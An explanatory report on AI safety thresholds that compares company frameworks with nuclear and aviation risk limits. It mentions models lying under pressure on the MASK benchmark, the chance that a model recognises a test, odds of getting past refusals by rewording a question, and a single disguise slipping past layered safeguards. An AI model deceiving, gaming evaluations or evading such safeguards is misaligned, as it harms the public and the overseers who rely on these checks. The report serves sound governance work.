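# Setting safety thresholds for AI systems: limits chosen by developers and limits imposed from outside

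## What a safety threshold is and what it takes to judge by one

A safety threshold is a point fixed in advance at which the developer of an AI system must add safeguards, hold back a release, or stop training. The term is used in the debate over frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models of the day, which companies such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind build. The debate concerns large harms, such as a terrorist group making a biological weapon with a chatbot's help, or operators losing control of an AI system. Engineers in older industries learned where the danger lay partly from accidents, which nobody wants to rely on for harms this large.

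The dangers are also hard to predict. In *Dario Amodei's prepared remarks from the AI Safety Summit* (Amodei, 2023), Anthropic's chief executive told governments that developers can predict the general pace of improvement but not when a model will acquire a particular skill. He compared this to a car industry in which any new car might spontaneously gain a dangerous new power. With a threshold, the developer decides in advance how it will respond to a skill, then keeps testing for it.

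The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit research group, first suggested that companies write such limits down, and in September 2023 Anthropic became the first major developer to do so. OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published similar policies, now usually called safety frameworks, by June 2024, when Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung surveyed the field in *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024). In May 2024 sixteen companies signed up to the UK and Republic of Korea governments' *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024). They promised to set thresholds beyond which they would consider a severe risk intolerable and, in the extreme, not to develop or deploy a model. Twelve companies published or updated a framework during 2025, according to Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) in the *International AI Safety Report*. Governments have started to make the practice compulsory.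 Anthropic (2026) pointed to California's SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the codes of practice under the EU AI Act, which call on developers to write and publish frameworks for catastrophic risk. Amodei had hoped for roughly this in 2023, when he described company policies as a prototype for regulation and not a substitute for it.

### The parts of a threshold

Applying a threshold requires six things: a quantity to measure, a cut-off, a test procedure, a judge, a consequence, and a rule for changing the other five. A speed limit has all six, and the driver chooses none of them. The quantity is speed, and the cut-off is the number on the sign. The police measure speed with radar, a court hears disputes, the consequence is a fine, and the highway authority decides whether to change the limit.

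The first AI safety framework (Anthropic, 2023) included a limit on autonomous replication, a model's ability to gather resources, copy itself and survive without human help. Anthropic listed tasks that such a model would need to manage. A model that succeeded at half of them would move up to "AI Safety Level 3", which required much stronger security.

| Component | Anthropic's 2023 limit on autonomous replication | Who held it |
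|---|---|---|
| Quantity | Success rate over a list of tasks | Anthropic, with advice from ARC Evals, an outside evaluator now called METR |
| Cut-off | 50% | Anthropic, with the same advice |
| Test procedure | Tests at every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every three months | Anthropic |
| Judge | The company's own assessment of the results | Anthropic |
| Consequence | Pause training until the stronger security is in place | Anthropic |
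| Amendment | A vote of the board, after consulting a trust whose members have no financial stake | Anthropic |

Anthropic meant its tests to give a warning at about a sixth of the effective compute at which the real danger would begin. Effective compute is roughly the computation a model would have needed if training methods had not improved, so it rises with both bigger training runs and better techniques. If a model falls just short of the cut-off at one test and its effective compute has grown fourfold by the next, it is then at about four sixths of the dangerous level, and the company still has room to stop. This works only if the tests' cut-off is in fact a factor of six below the danger, and that factor was an estimate. It also depends on elicitation, the effort testers make to bring out the most a model can do. Anthropic therefore counted whatever a model could do after additional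 training costing less than 1% of the original run.

A less conspicuous but equally important provision covered models that crossed the cut-off before the safeguards were ready. Anthropic would pause training and examine whether the test had been overly conservative. If it concluded that the test had been, and that the model was far from the dangerous level, it would write new tests, update the policy and resume training. This is sensible in a young science, but it also allowed Anthropic to decide that a test its own model had failed was too strict, and to replace it.

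An outside body can take over any of the six parts without taking over the rest. Under the EU AI Act, legislators chose the quantity, the cut-off and the consequences for the largest models, but one consequence is that the developer must evaluate its own model. The Seoul signatories set their own thresholds, with input from their home governments "as appropriate". Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company still sets the thresholds, but it submits some of its risk reports to outside reviewers and recommends that third parties eventually judge every frontier developer's case for safety. Most real limits in AI lie somewhere between "developer-chosen" and "externally imposed".

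### What a threshold can measure

Researchers sort thresholds mainly by the quantity in the first row of that table. A compute threshold counts the arithmetic operations used to train a model. The European threshold is 10²⁵ operations, or ten million billion billion. A US executive order, since withdrawn, used 10²⁶ and mostly required notification and reports. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) supports compute limits because they are objective and give early warning, since a developer can forecast the number before training begins. It concedes that better algorithms keep lowering the amount of computation that a dangerous model needs. The Frontier Model Forum's *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), a brief from the industry's own safety body, adds that a compute threshold can miss small models with harmful abilities and give evaluators too many large,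 benign models to assess. Koessler and colleagues would use compute only as a first filter, to pick out models that deserve a closer look.

A capability threshold is defined by something a model can do. In Anthropic's current policy, one such threshold is the ability to significantly help people with a basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use a chemical or biological weapon. Capability thresholds are the most common type in company frameworks. A capability is more closely tied to harm than a count of operations is, and testers can at least try to measure it. But the danger also depends on how many people want to misuse the model, whether they can get access to it, and how well society has prepared. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) criticizes capability thresholds for capturing the possibility of harm while often neglecting such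 factors.

It can also be hard to tell whether a model has reached a capability threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) found that only one of Anthropic's capability thresholds at the time, the one for dramatic acceleration of AI research, included a precise number, and that the company did not indicate how it would measure it. In biology, Anthropic's models came to pass most of the quick tests, so the company could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing them did not show that the risk was high. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models are already available by the time such studies finish.

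A risk threshold limits the harm itself, stated as a likelihood and a severity. The standard example is from US aviation, where the probability of a failure that would prevent an aircraft from continuing to fly and landing safely should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. Risk thresholds are the most principled of the three types, and they let a company compare unlike dangers in the same unit, such as expected deaths, and direct its safety effort accordingly. But risk is harder to estimate for frontier AI than for aviation, which has long records and failures that engineers understand, because frontier AI has few past incidents and the failures that matter most may be new. Koessler and colleagues conclude that companies should use risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds for decisions. That seems right for now, though the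 capability thresholds will still depend on weak risk estimates, which fewer people will see.

Some proposals are called red lines. In the strict sense, a red line is a capability or behaviour that is unacceptable whatever the safeguards. A prohibition on AI systems that improve themselves without human involvement would be one. The term is also used loosely. When the companies signed at Seoul, the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East* quoted Beth Barnes, the head of METR, welcoming "red lines" at which AI would become too dangerous "without adequate mitigation", which describes an ordinary capability threshold. A strict red line helpfully leaves little to negotiate. A former researcher at a frontier company, interviewed for *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), called red lines "the dumbest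 possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". The interviewees disagreed about whether red lines would work, and one worry was that a line drawn too early would block useful research. Most proposed red lines are also vague. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) describes the existing definitions, including red lines, as largely qualitative or based on capabilities.

### Judging a model and judging a developer

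People put two different questions to a threshold. One is whether a model is safe enough to train or release. The other is whether its developer kept its word. (The inventors of these policies had something else in mind first. One of them, who worked with METR in 2023, recalls in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the leading aim was to make companies hurry up with safeguards.)

In February 2026 Anthropic gave up its pledge to pause if the capability of its models far outstripped safety research, a change that Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* linked to the fear that competitors would carry on regardless. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, gave the company credit for announcing the change in advance but argued that it had broken promises other people had relied on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, from the Centre for the Governance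 of AI (GovAI), a research organisation, was milder, arguing that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it will not follow. Both could judge the change at once, without establishing whether a particular Claude model was dangerous. By Anthropic's own account, the old thresholds had been a poor way to settle that question, because the company often could not tell whether a model had passed them.

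So a limit can be a fair standard for judging a developer's conduct even if it is a poor test of whether a model is safe. An outsider can check whether a company ran the tests it promised, as often as it promised, without knowing whether a score of 50% separates safe models from unsafe ones. A developer can keep every promise in a framework whose limits are too lax, or break a promise over a model that would have harmed nobody. Whether a developer broke a promise can also be disputed. From the start, Anthropic had reserved the right to amend its policy, and someone who considers the amendment rule part of the promise may see no breach.

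### Four tests

A threshold would need to meet four main requirements to serve both uses. This report adopts them as working criteria for comparing company policies with agreements and laws, and no standards body has endorsed them.

The limit has to be fixed before anyone knows the result because, as Koessler and colleagues point out, a company that has already built a model has a strong incentive to decide that whatever risk it finds is acceptable. Fixing the limit early removes that temptation, but it also tempts the company to produce a low risk estimate that falls below the limit.

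The second requirement is therefore that someone else can measure the threshold. The Seoul text says it should be possible to assess whether a company has breached its thresholds, but does not specify who should be able to. A recent case shows why that matters. *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that on 10 November 2026 Anthropic disclosed in a securities filing that it had met its threshold for AI-driven acceleration of research, which it defines as a doubling of the pace of progress. Anthropic based this on what it expected from future models and on its overall rate of progress, not on what it had observed in current models. There is a good argument for this approach, since benchmark results arrive after the research that produced them. But Anthropic has withheld some of its forecasts as commercially sensitive, so outsiders cannot check them.

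A limit must also be tied to harm, which tends to conflict with the first two requirements. A count of training operations meets those two well but is poorly tied to harm, and *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) uses it as an example of how a proxy can go wrong. One of the interviewed AI researchers said more generally that the more concrete a red line becomes, the less it has to do with the danger that prompted it. Risk thresholds, by contrast, are tied directly to harm but rely on estimates that an outsider can hardly verify.

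Finally, the party being judged must not be able to change the limit, though others may. A cut-off written in 2023 for systems not yet built was bound to need correcting, and even advocates of compute limits want regulators to be able to revise them quickly. Anthropic's policy went through nine versions between September 2023 and July 2026, and its *Risk Report* (2026), published that August, lists updated thresholds for automated AI research and for novel biological and chemical weapons. Some or all of those changes may have been improvements. But an aircraft manufacturer whose failure estimate is too high has to persuade a regulator to change the one-in-a-billion figure, while under the 2023 policy Anthropic needed only its own board's approval to change the 50% figure.

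## Turning an acceptable level of risk into a limit that can be tested

Regulators of nuclear power, factories and aircraft have used numerical limits on risk for decades. They set these limits in proportion to the risks people already lived with, rather than calculating them from first principles. Turning a limit on deaths into something an engineer could check on a particular machine proved harder. AI developers who want to use risk limits have to do both with far less data.

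### How older industries chose their numbers

American law has required "adequate protection" of the public from nuclear power since 1954, but has not defined the term. Until 1975 nobody had a method for estimating a reactor's overall risk, so regulators relied on cautious assumptions about hypothetical accidents. Advisers to the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) recommended numerical goals in 1979, shortly after the accident at Three Mile Island. The commissioners adopted a final version in 1986, according to the NRC's 2025 history, *Development of Safety Goals and Implementation of the Safety Goal Policy*.

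The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) wanted nuclear power to add no significant risk to any individual's life and health. For an average person living within a mile of a plant, the risk of prompt death from a reactor accident should not exceed 0.1% of the risk of prompt death from all other accidents. If other accidents kill 5 people in 10,000 each year, a reactor may add an annual risk of at most 5 in 10 million. A second objective applies the same percentage to cancer deaths among people within ten miles. Many in the industry had asked for 1%. The NRC defended 0.1% as low enough for people near a plant to have no special concern about it, but conceded that a risk above that level would not necessarily be significant.

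Nobody can observe a risk of 5 in 10 million, and estimates of how many people an accident would kill were especially uncertain. The NRC therefore also considered limiting the chance of an earlier event, severe damage to the reactor core, to 1 in 10,000 per year of operation. This figure did not follow mathematically from the 0.1%. The advisers proposed it in 1980, and an industry group defended it by arguing that accidents as serious as Three Mile Island should happen only about once in several decades across all reactors. The commissioners put it in their 1983 trial policy, left it out in 1986, and in 1990 endorsed it as a useful benchmark but not a requirement.

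NRC staff also tried to connect core damage to deaths by limiting the chance of a large release of radioactive material to one in a million per reactor per year. In 1993 they reported that any definition of "large" would make this limit several orders of magnitude stricter than the 0.1% objectives it was supposed to represent, and the commissioners let them abandon the effort. Even with detailed engineering models, a limit on a measurable proxy can differ greatly from the limit on harm it is meant to represent.

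Britain treated the choice of level more openly as a question for the public. In 1986 Sir Frank Layfield, who had led the inquiry into the Sizewell B reactor, recommended that the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the workplace safety regulator, publish the risks it considered tolerable so that people could debate them. HSE's *The tolerability of risk from nuclear power stations* (1988) was the result. HSE revised it in 1992, after public comment and a second inquiry, and gave these levels:

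| Annual risk of death | What it applies to | HSE's reason |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | The most that a substantial group of workers should bear | Roughly the highest risk that large groups of British workers ordinarily accepted; only fishermen and small groups such as divers exceeded it |
| 1 in 10,000 | The most that any member of the public should bear from a large industrial plant | Ten times stricter than for workers, and about the average risk of dying in a traffic accident |
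| 1 in 100,000 | Benchmark for new nuclear power stations | Proposed after the inquiry into the planned Hinkley Point C station; HSE judged it broadly achievable and measurable |
| 1 in 1,000,000 | Level below which HSE would not expect costly improvements | About the risk of electrocution at home, which does not change how people behave |

If a plant's risk falls between the upper and lower limits, its operator must still reduce that risk as far as is reasonably practicable, which usually means until the cost of a further reduction is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. HSE calls such a risk tolerable, meaning that people live with it for some benefit and expect someone to keep working to reduce it. This arrangement would suit AI, because a developer facing a single limit has little reason to reduce risk further once it meets that limit.

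Aviation's best-known safety limit, one in a billion per flight-hour, goes back to Concorde. British authorities in the 1960s estimated that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight-hours, and that faults in aircraft systems caused about a tenth of them. They reasoned that system faults in a new aircraft should cause no more than one severe accident in ten million flight-hours. Checking that total would have meant adding up the probabilities of every hazard on the aircraft, so they assumed instead that an aircraft's systems can fail catastrophically in about 100 ways, and allowed each failure a hundredth of the total, or one in a billion per flight-hour. Europe's Joint Aviation Authorities used the same derivation and admitted in their *System Design and Analysis* that the figure of 100 was arbitrary. The US Federal Aviation Administration still uses the resulting limit, and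 says in its own *System Design and Analysis* (2024) that the limit, combined with fail-safe design, has produced acceptable safety in service.

The limit therefore applies to each kind of catastrophic failure, and the allowance for all of them together is a hundred times larger. Writers on AI can miss this distinction, as when *A Frontier AI Risk Management Framework* (Campos, Papadatos and colleagues, 2025) describes one in a billion as the acceptable frequency of catastrophic accidents, equivalent to one in 114,155 years of flying. The FAA says that its figures are not goals for the accident rate.

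Regulators also treat these numbers more as guides than as firm limits. The NRC decided in 1990 that its risk objectives should not serve as licensing standards, because the estimates were too uncertain, and it uses them mainly to judge whether its regulations are adequate. HSE's *Reducing Risks, Protecting People*, from 2001, calls the British limits guidelines and says they "rarely bite". Most industries do much better (the death rate in construction was then about 1 in 21,000 a year), and public concern often matters more than the calculated risk in deciding whether a risk is unacceptable. The FAA's one in a billion is guidance on how to comply with a rule that gives no number and requires catastrophic failures to be "extremely improbable". A manufacturer who calculates three in a billion may still pass, and one who meets the number may fail if experience suggests that the failure can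 happen. These industries are a good precedent for writing numbers down, but a weaker one for basing decisions on the numbers alone.

### From a risk limit to a capability limit

Koessler and colleagues want AI companies to work backwards from harm, as nuclear regulators do. The first step is to decide which harms count and how much risk of them is acceptable. This choice can leave out serious harm. The NRC's objectives cover deaths but not contaminated land, which was a large part of the damage at Fukushima in 2011. The next step is to build a risk model, which maps how an AI system's abilities could lead to the harm. The developer uses it to find the capability at which the risk would exceed the limit without added safeguards. That capability becomes the threshold, and the developer tests for it. Estimating the likelihood of each step towards harm can also show that a threshold is stricter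 than necessary, for instance because the people who would misuse the model cannot get access to it.

As an example with invented figures, suppose that 1,000 people a year attempt a certain kind of attack, each with a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding. The expected number of successes is 1,000 × 1/100,000, or 0.01 a year, which is one a century. If a new AI model raises each attacker's chance to 3 in 100,000, expected successes rise to 0.03 a year, or about one every 33 years. The model adds 0.02 expected successes a year, so it exceeds a limit of 0.01 extra successes a year.

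The same calculation in reverse gives the capability limit. If the developer allows 0.01 extra successes across 1,000 attackers, each attacker's chance of success can rise by 1 in 100,000. The developer therefore needs a threshold at the point where the model doubles that chance.

Nobody could test that directly, because an experiment with a good chance of telling 1 in 100,000 from 2 in 100,000 would need more than two million people in each of two groups, all attempting the attack. Suppose, though, that the risk model divides the attack into two stages: 1 attacker in 100 produces a workable plan, and 1 in 1,000 of those carries it out. If the AI model helps only with planning, doubling the overall chance means raising the first figure to 2 in 100. A study with about 2,300 volunteers in each group, working on a harmless stand-in for the planning task, would probably be enough to detect that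 rise, and would be expensive but feasible.

This convenience depends on assuming that the model makes no difference to the second stage. If a model exactly at the planning threshold also doubled the chance of success in the second stage, it would add 0.03 successes a year, three times the limit, and the planning test would not reveal it.

Safeguards enter the calculation in a similar way. Campos and colleagues relate the tolerated risk, the measured capability and the strength of the safeguards so that any two determine the third. In the example, a model that gives attackers a 3 in 100,000 chance stays within the limit if safeguards deny its help to at least half of them. A stronger model, giving a chance of 11 in 100,000, would need safeguards that deny its help to 90% of attackers. Campos and colleagues would have the developer pause development until it can achieve the required level.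 They would get many of the inputs by surveying experts. For example, a panel might estimate which cybersecurity tasks an AI model would have to master before a criminal group's odds of getting malware into a large American company rose by ten percentage points. Developers would then test the model on those tasks.

One way to judge whether 0.01 extra successes a year is a strict limit is to compare it with HSE's limit for industrial accidents. HSE regards the risk of an accident killing 50 or more people at a single industrial site as intolerable if it exceeds 1 in 5,000 a year, or 0.0002. If each successful attack killed 50 people, the invented limit would be fifty times looser. HSE based its figure on a real decision about a cluster of plants at Canvey Island on the Thames, whose risk ministers judged just tolerable after improvements. It warns that the figure may not suit very different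 dangers, such as burst dams, so an AI regulator could not simply copy it, but would still have to explain why its own limit was fifty times looser.

### What testing can show

Some quantities seem simple enough to measure without a risk model. For example, a developer might run trials of a safeguard until satisfied that it rarely lets harmful requests through.

If the true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For small p this is close to e^(−pn), which falls to 5% when pn is about 3. So after n trials with no failures, a tester can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below 3/n. At that confidence level, showing a rate below 1 in 100 takes about 300 trials with no failures. Showing a rate below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 trials with no failures, or about 47,000 with one failure.

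Automated testing makes it practical to run 30,000 trials, but the rule holds only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. If a tester writes 300 requests and rewords each one a hundred times, the results may provide little more evidence than 300 trials would. Attackers also search for requests that work and share them, so a low average failure rate is a poor guide to how well a safeguard will resist a determined person. Even a failure rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 100 failures a day for a product that receives a million harmful requests daily.

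For the rates that aviation deals in, testing becomes hopeless. Showing a rate below one in a billion per hour would take about three billion hours without a failure, or some 340,000 years. A thousand aircraft flying around the clock would need 340 years, and the manufacturer could not change the design in the meantime. In 1993 Ricky Butler and George Finelli, writing about life-critical software, argued that no statistical method gets around this. Running several separately written programs side by side does not help enough either, because nobody can show by experiment that they fail independently at such low rates. Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini came to a similar conclusion the same year. They pointed out that if all anyone knows about a system is that it has run for a certain time without failing, it has only about an even chance of running as long again. (Littlewood was also one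 of the experts who advised HSE on its tolerability limits.)

### Arguments in place of tests

Aircraft engineers calculate very low failure rates by combining higher ones. If two units each fail once in 100,000 hours, and they fail independently, both will fail in the same hour once in ten billion hours. Engineers can measure the first rate, but the second is correct only if the failures are independent. A single fire, leak or maintenance error can disable both units, so the FAA recommends separate studies to look for such common causes. It also requires that no single failure be catastrophic, however unlikely that failure seems.

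A developer who applies the same reasoning to AI, multiplying the miss rates of several safeguards, needs evidence that the safeguards fail for different reasons. If a model's own refusals, a filter on its answers and a check on user accounts each miss 1 attack in 100, and their failures are independent, together they should miss only 1 in a million. But one way of disguising a request might get past all three, and then the true figure could be much closer to 1 in 100.

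Software does not wear out at a steady rate, and the JAA left it out of the probability calculations because nobody can tell how many errors remain after testing. Regulators instead accept what the FAA calls development assurance, in which the manufacturer must specify what the system has to do, check that the specification is complete and correct, and verify that the design meets it, with more rigour where a failure would be worse. This is evidence of how carefully people built the system. This approach transfers poorly to AI models, because developers train a model's abilities into it instead of writing them to a specification.

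A safety case can combine these kinds of evidence into a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. For the invented model above, the main claim would be that it adds no more than 0.01 successful attacks a year. Three narrower claims would support it: that about 1,000 people attempt the attack each year, that the model helps only with planning, and that the safeguards stop at least half of the attackers from getting its help. Each needs its own evidence, such as crime statistics for the first, trials with volunteers for the second and attempts by hired attackers for the third. Campos and colleagues cite a growing body of work on safety cases for language models, including proposed cases that cover cyberattacks and models that pursue goals their developers did not intend.

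Unlike a bare test score, an argument of this kind lets a critic see which claim is weakest and attack it. But even a tidy argument can omit a route to harm that nobody thought of, and more evidence for the claims it does contain will not fix that. HSE dealt with a similar gap in nuclear power by adding an explicit margin. It judged that human error and other factors missing from the calculations would raise the probability of a large release by less than a factor of ten, so it widened its original estimate from one in a million a year to a range between that and one in 100,000.

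### Whether AI risk estimates are good enough

Many people object that setting limits this way makes guesses look more precise than they are. Koessler and colleagues accept much of this objection, so they would let risk limits inform decisions but not determine them.

The older industries give the objection some support, since they tended to leave out risks they could not estimate. The JAA did this with software, and in 1983 the NRC excluded sabotage from its safety goals because it had no basis for measuring the risk. Sabotage is closer to the main worry about AI misuse, since a terrorist using a chatbot poses the same kind of problem. How often people attempt such attacks depends on their intentions, which can change in response to the safeguards and cannot be inferred from records of component failures.

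The usual reply is that a company that releases a model accepts whatever risk comes with it, whether or not it states a number. Campos and colleagues argue that developers set their risk tolerance implicitly when they decide which safeguards are sufficient, and that most outsiders cannot tell what that tolerance is. In early 2025 they found no developer that had stated its tolerance explicitly. They would prefer regulators to set it through a democratic process, but until that happens they want developers to publish their own after public consultation. As a first step, they suggest describing the severity of a harm in words and putting a number only on its probability, such as a 10% yearly limit on the chance that a language model enables someone to damage critical infrastructure.

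This reply is right about what a release decision implies, but it does not show that writing the number down improves decisions. The NRC has limited evidence from a trial period in the 1980s, when it compared a few past decisions by experienced regulators with its new safety goals. The decisions were generally consistent with the goals, though the result depended on how the NRC applied the goals and treated the uncertainties. AI has no comparable body of experienced judgement to check the numbers against. This makes bad estimates more dangerous, but it also leaves decision-makers with less to rely on if they have no numbers.

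The case for numbers is strongest when developers publish the range of their estimates as well as the central figure. Suppose the 1,000 attackers in the example were a guess, and the true number was equally likely to be 100, 1,000 or 10,000. The model would then add 0.002, 0.02 or 0.2 successful attacks a year, against a limit of 0.01. A developer who favoured the lowest guess would pass easily. The NRC uses the mean and examines the uncertainty around it. Here the mean is 0.074, more than seven times the limit, and almost all of it comes from the possibility of 10,000 attackers. A calculation this uncertain should not settle whether to release the model, but it does show that a better estimate of how many people attempt such attacks would be more useful to the developer than another round of tests on the model.

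## Limits that developers set for themselves

AI developers rarely state how much harm they would accept, so most of the limits they set for themselves are capability thresholds. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI among the twelve developers that had published a safety framework by 2025.

### How a safety framework works

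The developer starts with a threat model, an account of how people could use an AI model to cause harm, or how the model could cause harm by itself. In a framework updated in December, xAI (2025) divided the making of a biological weapon into stages: planning an attack, finding a design, building it, testing it, and using the results to improve it. xAI then worked with outside biosecurity specialists to find the points, such as obtaining restricted materials, where an attacker is most likely to get stuck and where help from a model therefore matters most.

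Next, the developer sets a capability threshold. OpenAI's highest level for cybersecurity, called Critical, is unusually specific. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives two ways for a model to reach it. The first is to find unknown flaws of every severity in many well-protected real systems and write working attacks on them, all without human help. The second is to devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-protected target, given only a general goal.

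Developers test for dangerous capabilities with safer tasks that should give a warning before a model causes harm. xAI has used multiple-choice questions on hazardous knowledge, laboratory protocols with a deliberate mistake in them, and 40 professional hacking exercises. A low score is reassuring if the testers tried hard enough to draw out the model's abilities, but a high score leaves it largely unclear whether the model is dangerous, as Anthropic found in biology. The developer then usually turns to expert testers or to trials with volunteers.

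The framework then links the threshold to safeguards. Some protect the model's weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. Others stop users from getting dangerous help, for example by training the model to refuse or using a second AI system to check its answers. OpenAI requires safeguards for a Critical model during development as well as before release, because such a model could do damage while still inside the company.

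Finally, someone at the company has to decide whether the safeguards are good enough to go ahead. Companies leave themselves the most freedom at this step. A framework may define the dangerous capability in some detail and then require only that the safeguards be "sufficient" or "appropriate".

### How five companies word their limits

| Developer and version | Example of a limit | What the developer does when a model reaches it |
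|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, 2026 | AI doubles the pace at which AI capabilities improve | Sets out the risks and its safeguards in a published report |
| OpenAI, as applied in 2026 | The Critical cybersecurity level described above | Adds safeguards during development and before release |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model helps people with modest resources enough to add to the expected harm from weapons of mass destruction, on a severe scale | Makes a case that the model is safe, which company leaders review before general release |
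| Meta, February 2025 | A model would uniquely enable someone to carry out a catastrophic attack | Stops development and restricts access to a few experts |
| xAI, June 2026 | No published cut-off; the risk must be "acceptable" | May restrict features or users, or repeat the assessment |

The word "uniquely" makes Meta's limit depend on what else is available. If a competitor has already released a model that could help with the same attack, the limit may not apply to Meta's model. Google DeepMind's wording is closer to a risk threshold because it refers to expected harm, but it does not give a number for "severe".

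Even a numerical limit can be hard to write clearly. Anthropic's limit, as worded in February 2026, referred to AI compressing two years of progress into one. According to the company, readers noticed that this could mean doubling either researchers' productivity or the overall rate at which AI capabilities improve. In April the company said it meant the rate of improvement. The two measures could differ widely. If a shortage of computing power holds back research, staff who write code twice as fast may speed up progress only slightly.

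### xAI's pass marks

Of the five companies, xAI came closest to publishing a pass mark. In August 2025 it announced "quantitative thresholds" for its models (xAI, 2025), and it kept two of them in the December version. To be released, a model had to have a dishonesty rate below 1 in 2 on MASK, a public benchmark, and answer fewer than 1 in 20 "restricted" questions about biology and chemistry.

MASK measures whether a model will contradict what it believes. The tester asks a question neutrally, then asks it again in a situation that pressures the model to lie, and compares the two answers. For example, a model might correctly state that a manufacturer has recalled a product, then deny it when told to act as the manufacturer's press officer. Under xAI's limit, a model could lie in 49 of 100 such cases and still pass.

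xAI used this limit to address loss of control, reasoning that a tendency to deceive could make such a disaster more likely. The connection is loose. A model that lies when a user pushes it to is not necessarily one that would deceive its developer in pursuit of its own goals. A model could also behave well on MASK because it recognises the test, a problem that xAI acknowledged for evaluations of this kind.

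The limit on restricted questions measures something closer to a real danger, but how often the model answers depends heavily on how people ask. AI Lab Watch's *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* pointed out that xAI had not specified whether the 1 in 20 limit applied when users tried a jailbreak, a prompt designed to get around the model's refusals. An attacker can also keep rewording a question. If each rewording had an independent 1 in 20 chance of getting an answer, the attacker would have a better than even chance after 14 attempts and about a 90% chance after 45. Real attempts are not independent, and xAI also ran filters on these topics, so the true odds could be better or worse.

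xAI soon had to apply the MASK limit to a model that exceeded it, Grok Code Fast 1. It released the model anyway, explaining that it expected people to use it for programming and not as a general assistant, so the result did not "currently pose serious concerns". As *xAI's new safety framework is dreadful* objected, the limit made no exception for programming models. The same critique noted that xAI had not reported whether the model met the limit on restricted questions, and argued that meeting either limit would be little evidence of safety anyway.

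Later results on refusals were better. xAI's *Grok 4.20 Model Card* (2026), published in April, reported that the model refused almost all harmful requests in chat, even when testers tried to get around its safeguards. However, neither number appears in the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June. The company had planned in December to add more numerical thresholds, but it now refers to "risk tiers" that it does not publish, and decides whether a model has reached a threshold partly by "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence".

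Using judgment has some merit here, since the old numbers were poor measures of danger, but outsiders could use those numbers to check on xAI. The company had published a limit without exceptions, so anyone could see that it had made an exception for Grok Code Fast 1. Under the June framework, xAI could release the same model with the same score, and outsiders would have no pass mark to compare that score with.

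### How the policies compare with ordinary risk management

In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, six researchers at SaferAI, a research group, scored twelve companies' safety policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. For each score, they quoted the relevant passage and explained their reasoning. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere, a Canadian developer, scored lowest, at 8%. The median was 18%.

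| Part of the policy | Median score | Score if one company adopted the best practice of every company |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Safeguards | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing risks and setting limits | 17% | 39% |

The low totals partly reflect the ideal the researchers chose, a framework that three of them had helped to write. The researchers also scored what companies had promised, which may differ from what the companies do, and checked whether a commitment existed more than whether it was good. The second column of scores is harder to dismiss, because at least one company had already adopted each practice in it. A company that adopted all of those practices would score 54% overall, three times the median.

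Limits were among the companies' weakest areas. No company scored as high as 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate, and many used words such as "severe" without any condition that an outsider could check. Most scored close to zero on plans for finding dangers that nobody had listed in advance. A threshold can't guard against such dangers, because the developer has to know what to test for. For loss of control, companies tended to describe research they hoped to do instead of safeguards they would apply.

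SaferAI's researchers also found that companies used phrases such as "may consider" when describing the most important decisions, including whether to pause. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero for involving internal auditors. A company could fix these weaknesses without scientific progress, which may be why the gap between the median and the best practice is widest for governance. Several companies have rewritten their policies since the study, and xAI's removal of its numbers suggests that not all the revisions have gone in the direction the researchers wanted.

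### What happened when models reached the limits

In May 2025, before releasing Claude Opus 4, Anthropic acted on one of its own limits, which covered models that could help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic had not established that the model crossed this limit, but could not rule it out as it had for earlier models. As a precaution, it applied its stricter "AI Safety Level 3" safeguards, with tighter security for the model's weights and filters aimed narrowly at questions about such weapons.

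Anthropic had prepared for this in October 2024, when it published a non-binding plan with four layers of protection against misuse: vetting of customers who needed looser restrictions, classifiers that check questions and answers as they appear, slower checks afterwards, and a procedure for finding and patching new jailbreaks. It had less margin on security, where it met a standard that it had relaxed eight days before the release. The revised standard no longer had to cover sophisticated insiders, such as a skilled employee who sets out to steal the model's weights. Anthropic called the change minor, and it may have been realistic about what any company could prevent.

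On the night of 6 August 2026, while Astra was still in development, OpenAI concluded that it could not rule out the model having Critical cyber capabilities. It announced this the next day and paused all internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security rules. The rules included isolated test environments, limits on the model's access to networks and tools, and automated monitoring of its reasoning for signs of risky behaviour.

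OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) reported that a significant number of Astra training jobs and tests were still on hold. Staff were moving them to more secure systems one by one, starting with safety research. Monitoring alone used roughly 20% as much computing power as the monitored models used to generate their output.

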